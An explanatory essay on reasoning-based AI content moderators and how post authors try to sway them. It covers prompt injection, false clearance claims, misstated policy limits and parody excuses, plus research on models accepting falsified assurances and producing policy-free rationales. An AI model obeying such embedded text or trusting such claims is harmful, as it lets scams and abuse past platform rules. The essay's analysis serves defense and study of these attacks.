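# Adversaries who argue with the moderator: evasion of language-model content moderation

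## How do language models moderate posts, and what did they replace?

Content moderation means checking posts on an online service against the service's rules, and removing, labelling or restricting those that break them. Large platforms have long used a mix of automated filters and paid reviewers. They are now handing much of this work to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can process a written rule alongside a post and determine whether the rule applies.

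Language models give authors a new way to evade moderation. An author can disguise a post from a filter that matches words or scores patterns, but cannot argue with the filter. A language model can be swayed by remarks the author adds to the post, such as claims that it is satire, falls outside the rule, or has already been approved by a moderator. How well these remarks work depends on where the model is used in the moderation process and what other text it receives with the post.

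### One post's path through the system

When a user uploads a captioned photograph to a large social network, the platform first checks it against lists of known images and words. Hash-matching reduces the picture to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known forbidden images, while a keyword filter searches the caption for listed words. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, places these tools in the first generation of automated moderation. They catch exact matches well but miss slightly altered content.

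If no look-up finds a match, the post goes to a fixed classifier, a model trained to score content against set categories. Annotators have used the platform's guidelines to label thousands of earlier posts as violating or acceptable, and training has adjusted the model's parameters until its outputs match their labels. For this post it might return 0.7 for hate speech. The operator sets thresholds that determine what happens at each score. It might automatically remove everything above 0.95, leave everything below 0.4 alone, and send the rest for a closer look.

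Operators set the thresholds according to which errors they would rather make. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. A lower threshold for removal generally catches more violations but also removes more posts that break no rules.

People, often employed by contractors, have usually taken the closer look. According to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, Meta uses thousands of contractors around the world to review what its AI systems and users have flagged, among other tasks. Language models entered Meta's process at this stage, in a modest role. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* describes them taking posts out of the human review queue when the company was sure there was no violation. After the verdict, the platform may remove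 the post, add a warning label, reduce its reach or close the author's account. The author can then appeal, which starts another round of review.

Services divide moderation between software and people in different ways. On Bluesky, a smaller social network, classifiers from an outside company, Hive, apply six labels, including porn, nudity and self-harm, and human moderators apply three more (rude, intolerance and threat). *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as background to a benchmark discussed below. The labels that people apply depend most on who is speaking to whom and why, and they are also the ones for which a language model looks most attractive as a replacement.

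### From f(post) to f(policy, post)

A fixed classifier computes

verdict = f(post).

Annotators applied the policy when they labelled the training examples, and those labels shaped the classifier f, but f does not consult the policy when it classifies a post. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from similarities among the examples. When the platform changes a rule, somebody must collect new labels and retrain the model. Palla and colleagues add that relabelling the old data is often impractical, so the training set can contain labels from several versions of the rules.

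A reasoning moderator is a language model that reads a policy and a post, reasons about both, and returns a verdict:

verdict = f(policy, post).

Here the operator changes the rules by editing the policy text, and f stays the same. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on one such model, writes the policy as a list of rules, P = {r₁, …, rₙ}. The model returns a safe-or-unsafe judgment, the title of the rule that the content triggered and, optionally, a written trace of its reasoning. In OpenAI's examples, a gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats, and a review site could write one about reviews that look fake, without first gathering a training set.

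Reasoning moderators are also better than classifiers at weighing context. Many policies have exceptions that allow otherwise forbidden content for a stated purpose or in a stated setting. For example, a newspaper may quote a slur that a user may not direct at a neighbour. Palla and colleagues credit the better classifiers with real progress on sarcasm and coded language. These classifiers, which date from about 2018 onward, are built on models such as BERT that interpret each word using the words around it. But a classifier can only learn an exception indirectly, from enough labelled examples, whereas a reasoning moderator can apply the clause as written on the day the operator adds it.

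A language model reads the policy and the post as one continuous run of text, although the notation f(policy, post) shows them as separate inputs. Ordinary software keeps such inputs apart, so a program never mistakes the data for the instructions. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which documents a small model of this type, describes a template that assembles the custom policy and the material under review "into a single sequence". Markers show where each part begins, and the model is trained to treat the parts differently, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. Everything the model reads when it produces an answer, whoever wrote it, is called its context. A reasoning moderator's context includes both the operator's rules and a passage by someone who may want those rules misapplied.

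### Policy-as-prompt

The simplest way to build a reasoning moderator is to paste the moderation policy into a general-purpose language model's prompt. Palla and colleagues named this policy-as-prompt, though the practice is a little older than the name. In January 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), former heads of trust and safety at OpenAI and of civic integrity at Meta, published six tips for it in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*. They advised operators to format the policy with headings and bold type, ask for step-by-step reasoning, define key terms once and reuse them, split broad prohibitions into narrow categories, and list what a category excludes before what it includes.

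Their last suggestion was to put the most common category first in the policy, because they found that once a model fits a post into one category, it tends not to consider the next. In moderation, this often means describing permitted content before forbidden content. This order makes sense for ordinary traffic, most of which is harmless. However, a post that can pass for permitted content may not be checked against the forbidden categories, so an author who knows the policy's exceptions can write posts that imitate them.

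In 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti did not think the method was ready for production. General-purpose models cost too much per decision, ran too slowly for real-time use, and had trouble following long instructions. The two expected specialised models to fix these problems, and CoPE, a small model they later helped build, was one attempt to do so.

A year later, Palla and colleagues sorted the difficulties into five challenges. The first is converting a policy into a prompt. A guideline for human reviewers relies on background knowledge that a model may lack, and there is no large set of labelled examples to compensate for a badly phrased sentence. The second is the model's sensitivity to the prompt's structure and format. To test this, they had moderators label 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed into a music platform, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to classify the requests under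 differently presented versions of the same policy. A version with sections and bullet points scored best, and a wordy one scored worst. Two other versions scored almost the same, 78.90% with altered punctuation and 78.97% with concise phrasing, but disagreed about individual requests. A platform that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that switching between them changed the verdict for some users.

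The other three challenges concern the institution using the model more than the model itself. Platforms may come to favour rules that a model handles easily over rules that suit their communities, a risk Palla and colleagues discuss under technological determinism. Policy writers have to learn prompt engineering, and engineers who adjust prompts end up making policy without training in it. When a verdict is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it or the interaction of the two, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

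All five challenges concern the operator's half of the prompt. Palla and colleagues give less attention to the half that the post's author writes. One of the six categories they report on was "jailbreak", the usual name for attempts to talk a model out of its rules, but they varied the wording, format and amount of policy text, not the requests. Still, if punctuation changes that leave a policy's meaning intact can flip verdicts on borderline posts, a sentence in the post about the policy could plausibly flip them too.

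### Models built for the job

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models made for this task, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The operator supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a classification with its reasoning. OpenAI had developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. By 2026 there were several such models. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents another, lists DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard alongside OpenAI's as systems that accept policies or custom settings at run time.

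OpenAI acknowledged two limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so the older method may still be better for stable, well-documented kinds of harm. The new models are also slow and expensive to run over everything a platform publishes. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might matter, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

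Costs have fallen since Willner and Chakrabarti wrote, but reading every post would still be expensive. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $26 and $49 to run Google's Gemini 3.5 over 4,000 Bluesky posts, and the price rose as they supplied more of the policy. At the higher rate, reading all 1.14 billion posts they collected from Bluesky between March and December 2025 would cost about $14 million. And Bluesky's policy is short, at 3,014 words by their count, compared with 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta. Platforms have therefore mostly added reasoning moderators to the review stage of the older pipeline, after the cheaper checks, rather than replacing the pipeline.

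Their benchmark is also some of the best evidence on how well written policies work with real posts. Majumdar and colleagues labelled all 4,000 by hand and compared the models with Bluesky's deployed mixture of classifiers and people. The most realistic part of the test is a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 (combines the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
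| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 with the full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) with the full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 with the full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Majumdar and colleagues describe this as nearly tripling the platform's score, which is true of F1. But 2.7% of 1,000 is only 27 posts, so a handful of different verdicts would change these numbers considerably. The improvement is also all in recall. Bluesky's system missed most violations but flagged nothing wrongly, whereas nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were ones the annotators considered acceptable. A platform more concerned about wrongful removals than missed violations might reasonably choose not to adopt the model, or use it only to select posts for human review.

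A safety model does not necessarily become a reasoning moderator when its prompt includes a policy. Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned to detect a fixed list of harms, reached an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts using its own list and 0.24 when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy. Meta had made it from a general-purpose model that scored 0.44 with the same policy. The specialised training apparently reduced its ability to follow new rules.

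In the benchmark, detailed enforcement rules, which include the exceptions, roughly halved the rate at which models flagged random posts and brought it closer to the human rate. On posts that Gemma 4 labelled rude and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers independently judged these disagreements and agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases. A reasoning moderator's verdict is least settled where exceptions are involved, so someone trying to argue a post past it would do well to appeal to them first.

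### How far Meta has gone

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the most closely watched case. In its quarterly integrity report of May 2025, Meta wrote that language models were beginning to exceed human performance "for select policy areas" (quoted in an NPR story carried by WYSU, 2025). On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps, each once it consistently outperformed existing methods, and rely less on outside vendors. The announcement does not use the term "large language model", but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools run on them. Among other early results, Meta claimed that the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would keep a key role in the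 riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

The rollout moved faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to Meta's human reviewers. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the report, dates the shift to 50% to 2025. The Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026 and attributes the story to four people familiar with the matter. Both mention expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and said that, in tests since March, its language models had made 13% fewer errors than humans when enforcing policies and had caught 10% more actual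 violations.

In July, Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that users could often contest a mistaken ban only through more AI, which seems to conflict with the March assurance about appeals. In the autumn, Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its systems, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Those errors could have come from a language model or an older classifier, so these cases are weak evidence about reasoning moderators in particular.

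On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published criticism from Meta employees. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they called the transition a "mess" and described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. They said the systems took down acceptable posts because they missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder than before to get wrong decisions fixed. The accounts are anonymous, include no counts, and come from people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs, but these people are also the best placed to see the errors. Meta rejected the criticism and repeated its two figures from June, unchanged, now attributing them to its "latest tests".

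The figures and the complaints could both be accurate, because "13 percent fewer mistakes" is given without a baseline error rate. If human reviewers get 100 of every 1,000 removals wrong, the models get 87 wrong, but if people get 10 wrong, the models get about nine. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* had introduced the company's first data on global enforcement precision, which might have supplied a baseline, but Meta did not connect that data to the 13 percent figure in its statement to the Guardian. A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer errors, since a model that judges twice as many posts as people did, at an error rate 13 percent lower, makes 74 percent more mistakes in total.

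Meta says its results are true "on average" but doesn't specify which languages, policies or types of content it averaged over. If the average includes adult solicitation, where the drop was more than 60%, then other areas must fall short of 13%, and some could be worse than human review, as the employees allege about languages other than English. It is also unclear who decided what counted as a mistake. According to The Decoder, Meta's models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so showing that the models beat those reviewers requires a better standard than the reviewers' own verdicts, and Meta did not describe one. Because the models learn from past decisions, it is also uncertain how far they read a written policy when making a decision and how far they rely on what they learned of it in training, as a fixed classifier does.

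Meta's two percentages come with no indication that any of the test posts were written to persuade the model, and an average over everyday posts could improve by 13% while the model remained easy to persuade. Meta plainly expects authors who adapt to its moderators. Its March announcement recommends AI for areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams. In October 2026 it was using a new language model to find advertisements that look harmless but covertly lead people to illegal content, as MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) reported. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had responded to the March plan by asking for the results of its red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At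 Scale*, also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

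## What can an author say to the moderator inside a post?

Self-justifying content is a post that includes statements meant to influence the moderator's verdict. An author can make four kinds of statement. The author can tell the moderator what to do (an embedded instruction) or claim that someone has already checked, approved or exempted the post (a status claim). The author can also make a claim about what the rule means or where its boundary lies (a policy claim), or about the post's purpose or setting, such as satire, news or education (a context claim).

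An invented advertisement can illustrate all four. A seller offers a plug-in device that supposedly halves a household's electricity bill. The device does nothing, the advertised 70% discount is off a price the seller never charged, and the seller wrote the customer comments underneath. The platform's policy forbids advertisements that mislead people about what a product does or costs, but allows posts that reproduce one to criticise or mock it.

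To reject this advertisement, a reasoning moderator has to recognize four things: that its task is to apply the policy, that nobody has decided the case yet, that the policy forbids false claims about products, and that the post is a genuine offer that makes such claims. The seller can try to mislead the moderator about any of these.

| Kind of statement | What the seller adds | What the seller wants to change |
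|---|---|---|
| Embedded instruction | An order to approve the advertisement | The moderator's task |
| Status claim | A remark that compliance staff have already cleared it | The belief that the case is still open |
| Policy claim | A remark that the rule covers only products that injure people | The rule |
| Context claim | A remark that the advertisement is a parody of gadget scams | The reading of the post |

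### What a correct moderator does with each

The order to approve is no evidence that the advertisement complies with the policy. It works only if the model treats it as part of its instructions, which is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate's CV contains a hidden order to approve it for interview, and the model obeys. A correct moderator treats the seller's order as part of the advertisement and still applies the policy.

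An author who makes a status claim leaves the moderator's task unchanged but makes it look finished, for example by writing that staff have already cleared an advertisement. The advertisement itself cannot show whether this is true, because the record of any clearance is in the platform's own systems. A correct moderator therefore gives the claim no weight unless the platform supplies that record separately. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a real scam advertisement combined a status claim with an embedded instruction.

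The best evidence on how models handle assurances of this kind comes from software security, where language models check code for vulnerabilities. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different surrounding text. In some versions an earlier analysis had supposedly found the code safe, and in others it had found it vulnerable. Detections and false alarms shifted by an average of 23.5% between the two. Attributing the code to a senior or a junior author also shifted the verdicts, by 18.4% on average. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the verdict depends on the context as well as the code, whereas researchers had treated it as depending on the code alone.

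In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) showed models notes from a program that analyses code, and falsified some of them. A false assurance that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. A false alarm that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. The models tended to look for the check reported missing and find it, but they often accepted the false assurance without looking.

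The seller's status claim is also an assurance, and it is harder to test than Liu and Gao's notes, because the models in their study could have looked for the missing check in the code they were given. But those notes came from a tool that the models had some reason to trust. A moderator has much less reason to trust a remark inside an advertisement, so the effect there could be smaller.

The moderator can check a claim about the policy because the policy is in its context. If the seller says that the rule covers only products that injure people, the moderator should reread the rule and find no such limit. Majumdar and colleagues did something similar in the Bluesky benchmark by requiring their models to list exact policy excerpts that supported each decision, including decisions to allow a post. Software could compare those excerpts with the policy and catch a limit that only the seller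 had mentioned.

But models can also choose a quotation to fit a verdict they have already reached. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this problem at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. When they rewarded models for matching the correct label, some learned to justify the label with well-structured rationales that had no basis in the policy. They point out that a compiler can find errors in code, but no equivalent exists for checking the steps of a moderation argument.

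When a verdict depends on one sentence of the policy, an author's claim about the policy needs to supply only that sentence. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark in which the rules vary from case to case, includes rulesets that explicitly permit some kinds of offensive content. Claude Sonnet 4 passed a text that belittled millennials because the ruleset permitted prejudice based on age. An author who convinced the model that such a permission existed would get the same result without changing the actual rules.

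With the parody remark, the author tries to change how the moderator interprets the advertisement, not the policy itself. If the remark were true, the exception might well apply. A correct moderator checks it against the rest of the post, which is easy here because the advertisement has a price and a working purchase button, and a parody has no obvious need to take people's money. It is harder to decide how far to trust a claim about context when nothing else in the post contradicts it.

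Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, draw much the same line between policy and context claims. They write that a hate-speech verdict depends on where the boundary of hate speech lies and on how the moderator interprets the text, and they designed separate attacks on the two. An author's remark can be read as either kind of claim. "Everybody exaggerates in advertising" might mean that the rule tolerates exaggeration or that readers won't take this advertisement literally. One way to decide is to ask whether the remark, if true, would change the verdict on other sellers' advertisements as well, which would make it a policy claim, or only on this one, which would make it a context claim. The truth of a status claim depends on what happened at the platform, and an instruction is neither true nor false.

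### Hiding the content is a different strategy

Authors also evade moderation by obfuscation, which means disguising content rather than defending it, so that the moderator fails to recognise it. The seller might misspell the promise about electricity bills in a way that customers can still read. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested several disguises on seven hate-speech classifiers, including changes to spelling and to the spacing between words. Such disguises work when the moderator extracts less from the post than a human reader does.

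Unlike obfuscation, self-justifying content gives the moderator more to read. The parody remark can excuse the promise about electricity bills only if the moderator recognises that promise. A platform can defeat much obfuscation by correcting the spelling and showing the model what a customer would see, but this does nothing about a plainly written claim that the advertisement is a parody, because the model can still read it.

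An author can also hide the argument from people while leaving it readable to the model. For this reason, Unit 42 classifies attacks on AI systems that read web pages partly by how attackers embed their text and partly by how they word it. Hiding a status claim gives the moderator no reason to believe it and, if anything, counts against the author. People label a parody mainly for human readers, so an honest author has little reason to hide the label from them.

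### Why the seller's remarks reach the model at all

The policy and the post share one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can also contain other material. Liu and colleagues' sample prompt includes the account's name, biography, follower count and some of its recent content. The seller wrote several of these too, so a remark meant for the moderator can appear outside the advertisement.

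Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely know how to fix. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers now send their own command separately from the visitor's text, so the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no such fix, because a model doesn't handle instructions and data separately and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers around the post as useful but not a hard security boundary.

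Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation of why the markers fall short in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Chat models use tags to separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages, outside documents and the model's own reasoning. The researchers placed identical passages inside different tags and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. When they then gave the model text whose style conflicted with its tag, the probe's readings mostly matched the style. Plain statements about who was speaking also influenced the readings.

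The readings also predicted behaviour. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get AI agents to leak private data by planting instructions in material the agents read. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the probe showed the least confusion about the source of the text, and 70% where it showed the most. This is relevant to the seller's status claim as well as the order to approve, because the model could mistake a remark written like a compliance note for the platform's own text.

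Telephone networks once had a comparable problem. They carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so whistling into the phone could control the switch, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. In the 1980s, telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel, and the whistling stopped working. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a similar separation inside a language model. It gives each token one of two internal representations, depending on whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data, so the difference no longer depends on wording or markers alone.

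Even perfect separation would deal mainly with the embedded instruction, because a moderator still has to read the advertisement and draw conclusions from it. The parody remark can influence the model's decision even when the model correctly treats it as data from the seller, since that data is what the model is supposed to assess. Separation would help with a status claim only if the model had treated the claim as the platform's own text. If the model correctly attributes the claim to the seller but still accepts it as true, the fault is in how the model weighs evidence.

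A platform can't solve this by having the model ignore everything authors say about themselves, because some verdicts depend on it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed. The same word can express solidarity between members of a group or contempt from outside it. In their collection of 300 posts, people from those groups had labelled each use. They were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, because the post often didn't show whether the author did. A moderator has to rely on whatever signs of membership it can find, and anyone can imitate those signs.

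Chance and Chang compared eight language-model systems, four of them built for moderation, and tried to steer them by adding explanations of reclaimed and derogatory usage to the prompt. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt responded. A platform that wants to correct its moderator by editing text therefore needs a system that responds to added text, but people who write posts can add text too. The explanations changed the models' stated reasons more than their verdicts, so a long discussion of the seller's parody remark in a moderator's reasoning is weak evidence that the remark affected its decision.

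False context readily changes models' answers in other settings. Liu and Gao cite ClashEval, a test in which models replaced their own correct answer with one from an incorrect retrieved document more than 60% of the time, though less often when the error was implausible. The kind of judgment probably matters too. Shahriar and colleagues found that judgments about code vulnerabilities were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to surrounding text when they required reasoning about what the code means as when the vulnerability had a recognisable surface pattern. If moderation is similar, a seller can sway the moderator more easily under a rule against "misleading" advertisements than under a list of banned products.

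### What a fixed classifier makes of the same remarks

A fixed classifier does not interpret a policy or instructions, so it cannot follow the order to approve. It also cannot infer that a parody would fall under an exception, or that a cleared advertisement needs no second check. The seller's remarks can still change its score because they add words to the text being scored.

Early spam filters show the arithmetic. A naive Bayes filter starts with the odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each word:

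odds(spam) = prior odds × ∏ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate).

If one word in the advertisement is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, ten added words that are each 1.5 times as common in legitimate mail more than cancel it, because 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) reports that Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that naive Bayes filters were extremely vulnerable to such added words. A spammer does need many innocent words to outweigh one incriminating one, which is why the programmer Paul Graham had played down the danger, but adding them takes almost no effort.

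Gröndahl and colleagues pointed out that a message containing abuse is abusive however many friendly words surround it, so a classifier that weighs the two against each other judges hate speech poorly. One of their classifiers, trained on Wikipedia comments, had an F1 score of 0.75 on hateful text. Appending common words from harmless comments cut that to 0.47, and retraining on altered examples raised it to 0.67.

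More recent classifiers consider word order, but they also learn shortcuts from their training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited comments to remove surface patterns while keeping the meaning, then measured how much two toxicity classifiers' predictions changed. Both classifiers depended on all ten patterns tested, including the names of demographic groups, interjections and the frequency of words such as "you".

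So the seller's parody remark might lower a classifier's score if acceptable posts in the training data often contained similar words. The remark wouldn't need to be true or relevant. A filter that only counts words can barely distinguish a statement that the advertisement is a parody from a statement that it isn't.

Word associations still influence reasoning moderators. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examines comments that GPT-4o flagged as toxic although human annotators had considered them benign, including comments with no offensive terms. Such associations complicate any experiment on self-justifying content. If a moderator approves the advertisement once the seller adds the parody remark, the argument itself may have changed the decision, or the extra harmless text may have made the post look more like acceptable ones. A control version with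 equally harmless but irrelevant words would help distinguish these explanations.

### Borderline cases

Authors can be wrong about a policy without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a second seller offers a heater that works as described, at a discount from a price that was in force for only one day. The platform's guidelines require a month, but the seller believes one day is enough and says so in the advertisement. This is a policy claim like the scammer's, because the four kinds depend on what a statement is about, not on the author's motives. A correct moderator reads the guidelines and rejects the discount. The seller's sincerity could reasonably affect the platform's response, such as whether it explains the rule or closes the account. If the seller had described the rule correctly, the same check would have confirmed it.

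A true context claim can still fail to excuse a post. Suppose a comedian makes a real parody of the electricity gadget, with absurd promises and invented customers, but adds a link through which people can buy the actual device at the false discount. The post is a parody, as the comedian claims, but the exception only covers reproducing misleading advertising to criticise or mock it, not selling the device. The instructions in *GMP* explicitly classify a text as unsafe if it contains anything forbidden, even when the rules permit everything else in it.

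The moderator can start by checking what the exception covers. If it wouldn't cover a post with a purchase link even when the parody is genuine, the moderator doesn't need to determine whether the parody is genuine. This would make many disputes about an author's intent unnecessary.

Quotation is the hardest of these cases. A consumer journalist copies the scam advertisement into a post to warn readers, including the order to approve it. The moderator now sees the order word for word, but the journalist is not giving it. Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models recognize the difference in replies that repeat hateful or false statements in order to oppose them. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech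 and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When it made this mistake, it wrongly flagged the reply as hateful or false 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it had read the reply correctly. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones, but current moderators still have to distinguish use from mention.

The moderator can mishandle a quoted instruction in two ways. It might treat the instruction as the journalist's own attack and remove a useful warning. It might also follow the instruction and approve the post. Approval is the right verdict, but the moderator would have reached it for the wrong reason, and a test that recorded only verdicts would count it as a success.

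A real example is Unit 42's article, which reproduces instructions that attackers had planted on web pages. In an opening note, Unit 42 asks AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands in it. The note is honest, and it is both an embedded instruction and a context claim. A moderator that rejected every page with text addressed to a machine would remove the article along with the scams it describes. A correct moderator would not follow the quoted instructions and would judge the page by how it uses them. A scammer could also present their own advertisement as a warning about someone else's, but a working purchase button would be evidence against that claim.

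## When should a moderator believe what a post says about itself?

Several large platforms tell authors to explain certain posts, and their rules make the verdict depend partly on whether the author did so. A moderator that ignored everything authors say about their own posts would misapply those rules, although a scammer's parody label could not fool it. The rules invite context claims, one of the four kinds of statement an author can make.

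### Rules that ask for an explanation

YouTube allows some videos that would otherwise break its rules if they have educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context. It first checks for a violation, then looks at what context the video has and where it appears. Authors can give basic facts (who appears, when and where it happened, why the footage is there), condemn or rebut what the video shows, or discourage viewers from imitating it. For the riskiest material, including hate speech and graphic violence, YouTube says "we require context in the VIDEO or AUDIO", because viewers may not see a title or description when another site embeds the video. Some material, such as instructions for building a bomb to injure people, may get no exception whatever context the author adds.

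Meta's policy on terrorist groups, cartels and similar organisations, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, also asks for a statement. It allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but users must "clearly indicate their intent", and Meta removes unclear posts by default. Directly quoting an organisation in the most serious tier counts as supporting it unless a caption condemns it, discusses it neutrally or reports news. One sentence from the author can therefore determine whether a quotation is allowed. Meta told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, to reduce subjectivity and bias.

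Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy is less demanding. It lets people repeat slurs or someone else's words to condemn or report them "where the speaker's intention is clear", and Meta has deleted an older sentence that required people to indicate their intent in some other kinds of speech. Both policies allow satire only if the author is ridiculing or criticising the offending material, for example by putting it in someone else's mouth. Labelling a post "satire" is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet that test. In a 2025 submission on online harms, TikTok listed similar exceptions for documentary, educational, medical and scientific, satirical and artistic content, and for counterspeech (replies that oppose harmful speech).

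A moderator that overlooks an author's stance can mistake counterspeech for the speech it opposes. In tests by Gligorić and colleagues, a fake-news classifier labelled 98% of the replies correcting misinformation as misinformation, and GPT-4 mislabelled 10%. Informal posts often repeat other people's words without quotation marks, so a phrase such as "the claim that" may be the only sign that the author disagrees.

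But honest authors don't always explain themselves. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* concerned two posts that relayed a designated group's orders to kill and added no commentary. The Board found that both broke Meta's rule, but a majority supported leaving them up as newsworthy, while a minority thought they should be removed. The majority reasoned that people communicate in fragments during a conflict, so outsiders can miss their motives. This argument also applies well outside war zones, because people who write for friends often leave out context that a stranger or a model would need.

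### What the moderator can check

A moderator can check some claims against the post itself. If a caption advertises a surgeon's commentary, the moderator can check whether the audio contains it. Other claims need outside records. For example, the platform may have a record of whether an account belongs to a verified news organisation, but the moderator can use it only if the platform shares it. The author's purpose is harder to check. Anyone can type "for educational purposes", and often nothing in the post or the records would look different if the claim were false.

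Wolitzky's MIT course notes *Lecture 4* (2024) describe the same division in economic theory. When information is verifiable, the truth limits which messages a sender can send. When it is unverifiable and messages carry no direct penalty, any sender can send any message. For example, a surgeon and a collector of gory clips can both call a video educational, but only the surgeon can point to a hospital's record of the operation.

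YouTube asks for basic facts, which moves authors towards claims that somebody could check. It also warns that "Don't try this at home" may not earn an exception without an explanation of the possible harm. YouTube's reasoning is mostly that context can make a video less harmful to viewers. This partly avoids the problem of sincerity, because an author can fake a teacher's motives but can't fake a good refutation. If a video repeats the claim that vaccines contain microchips and then refutes it properly, viewers get the refutation even if the uploader only wanted clicks.

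Current models often apply exceptions without this kind of checking. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with written policies. When the model could apply each rule independently, GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of violations in 54.0% of cases. After the researchers added exceptions and conditional requirements, its score fell to 35.3%, and the score of the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 38.6% to 2.0%. Exceptions became the main source of error for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, while missing other details that ruled it out.

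The scoring was strict because a typical case had about six violations, and a single error meant the case didn't count as a match. Zhang and colleagues also had no human baseline, and they studied chatbot conversations rather than social media posts. But a dishonest author could exploit the mistake they describe by putting the phrase in the post.

### When costless statements inform

Economists call costless, unverifiable communication cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates it with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who has a demanding job and an undemanding one. The employer can believe Sally if she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, because she then has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer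 will learn nothing from her claim.

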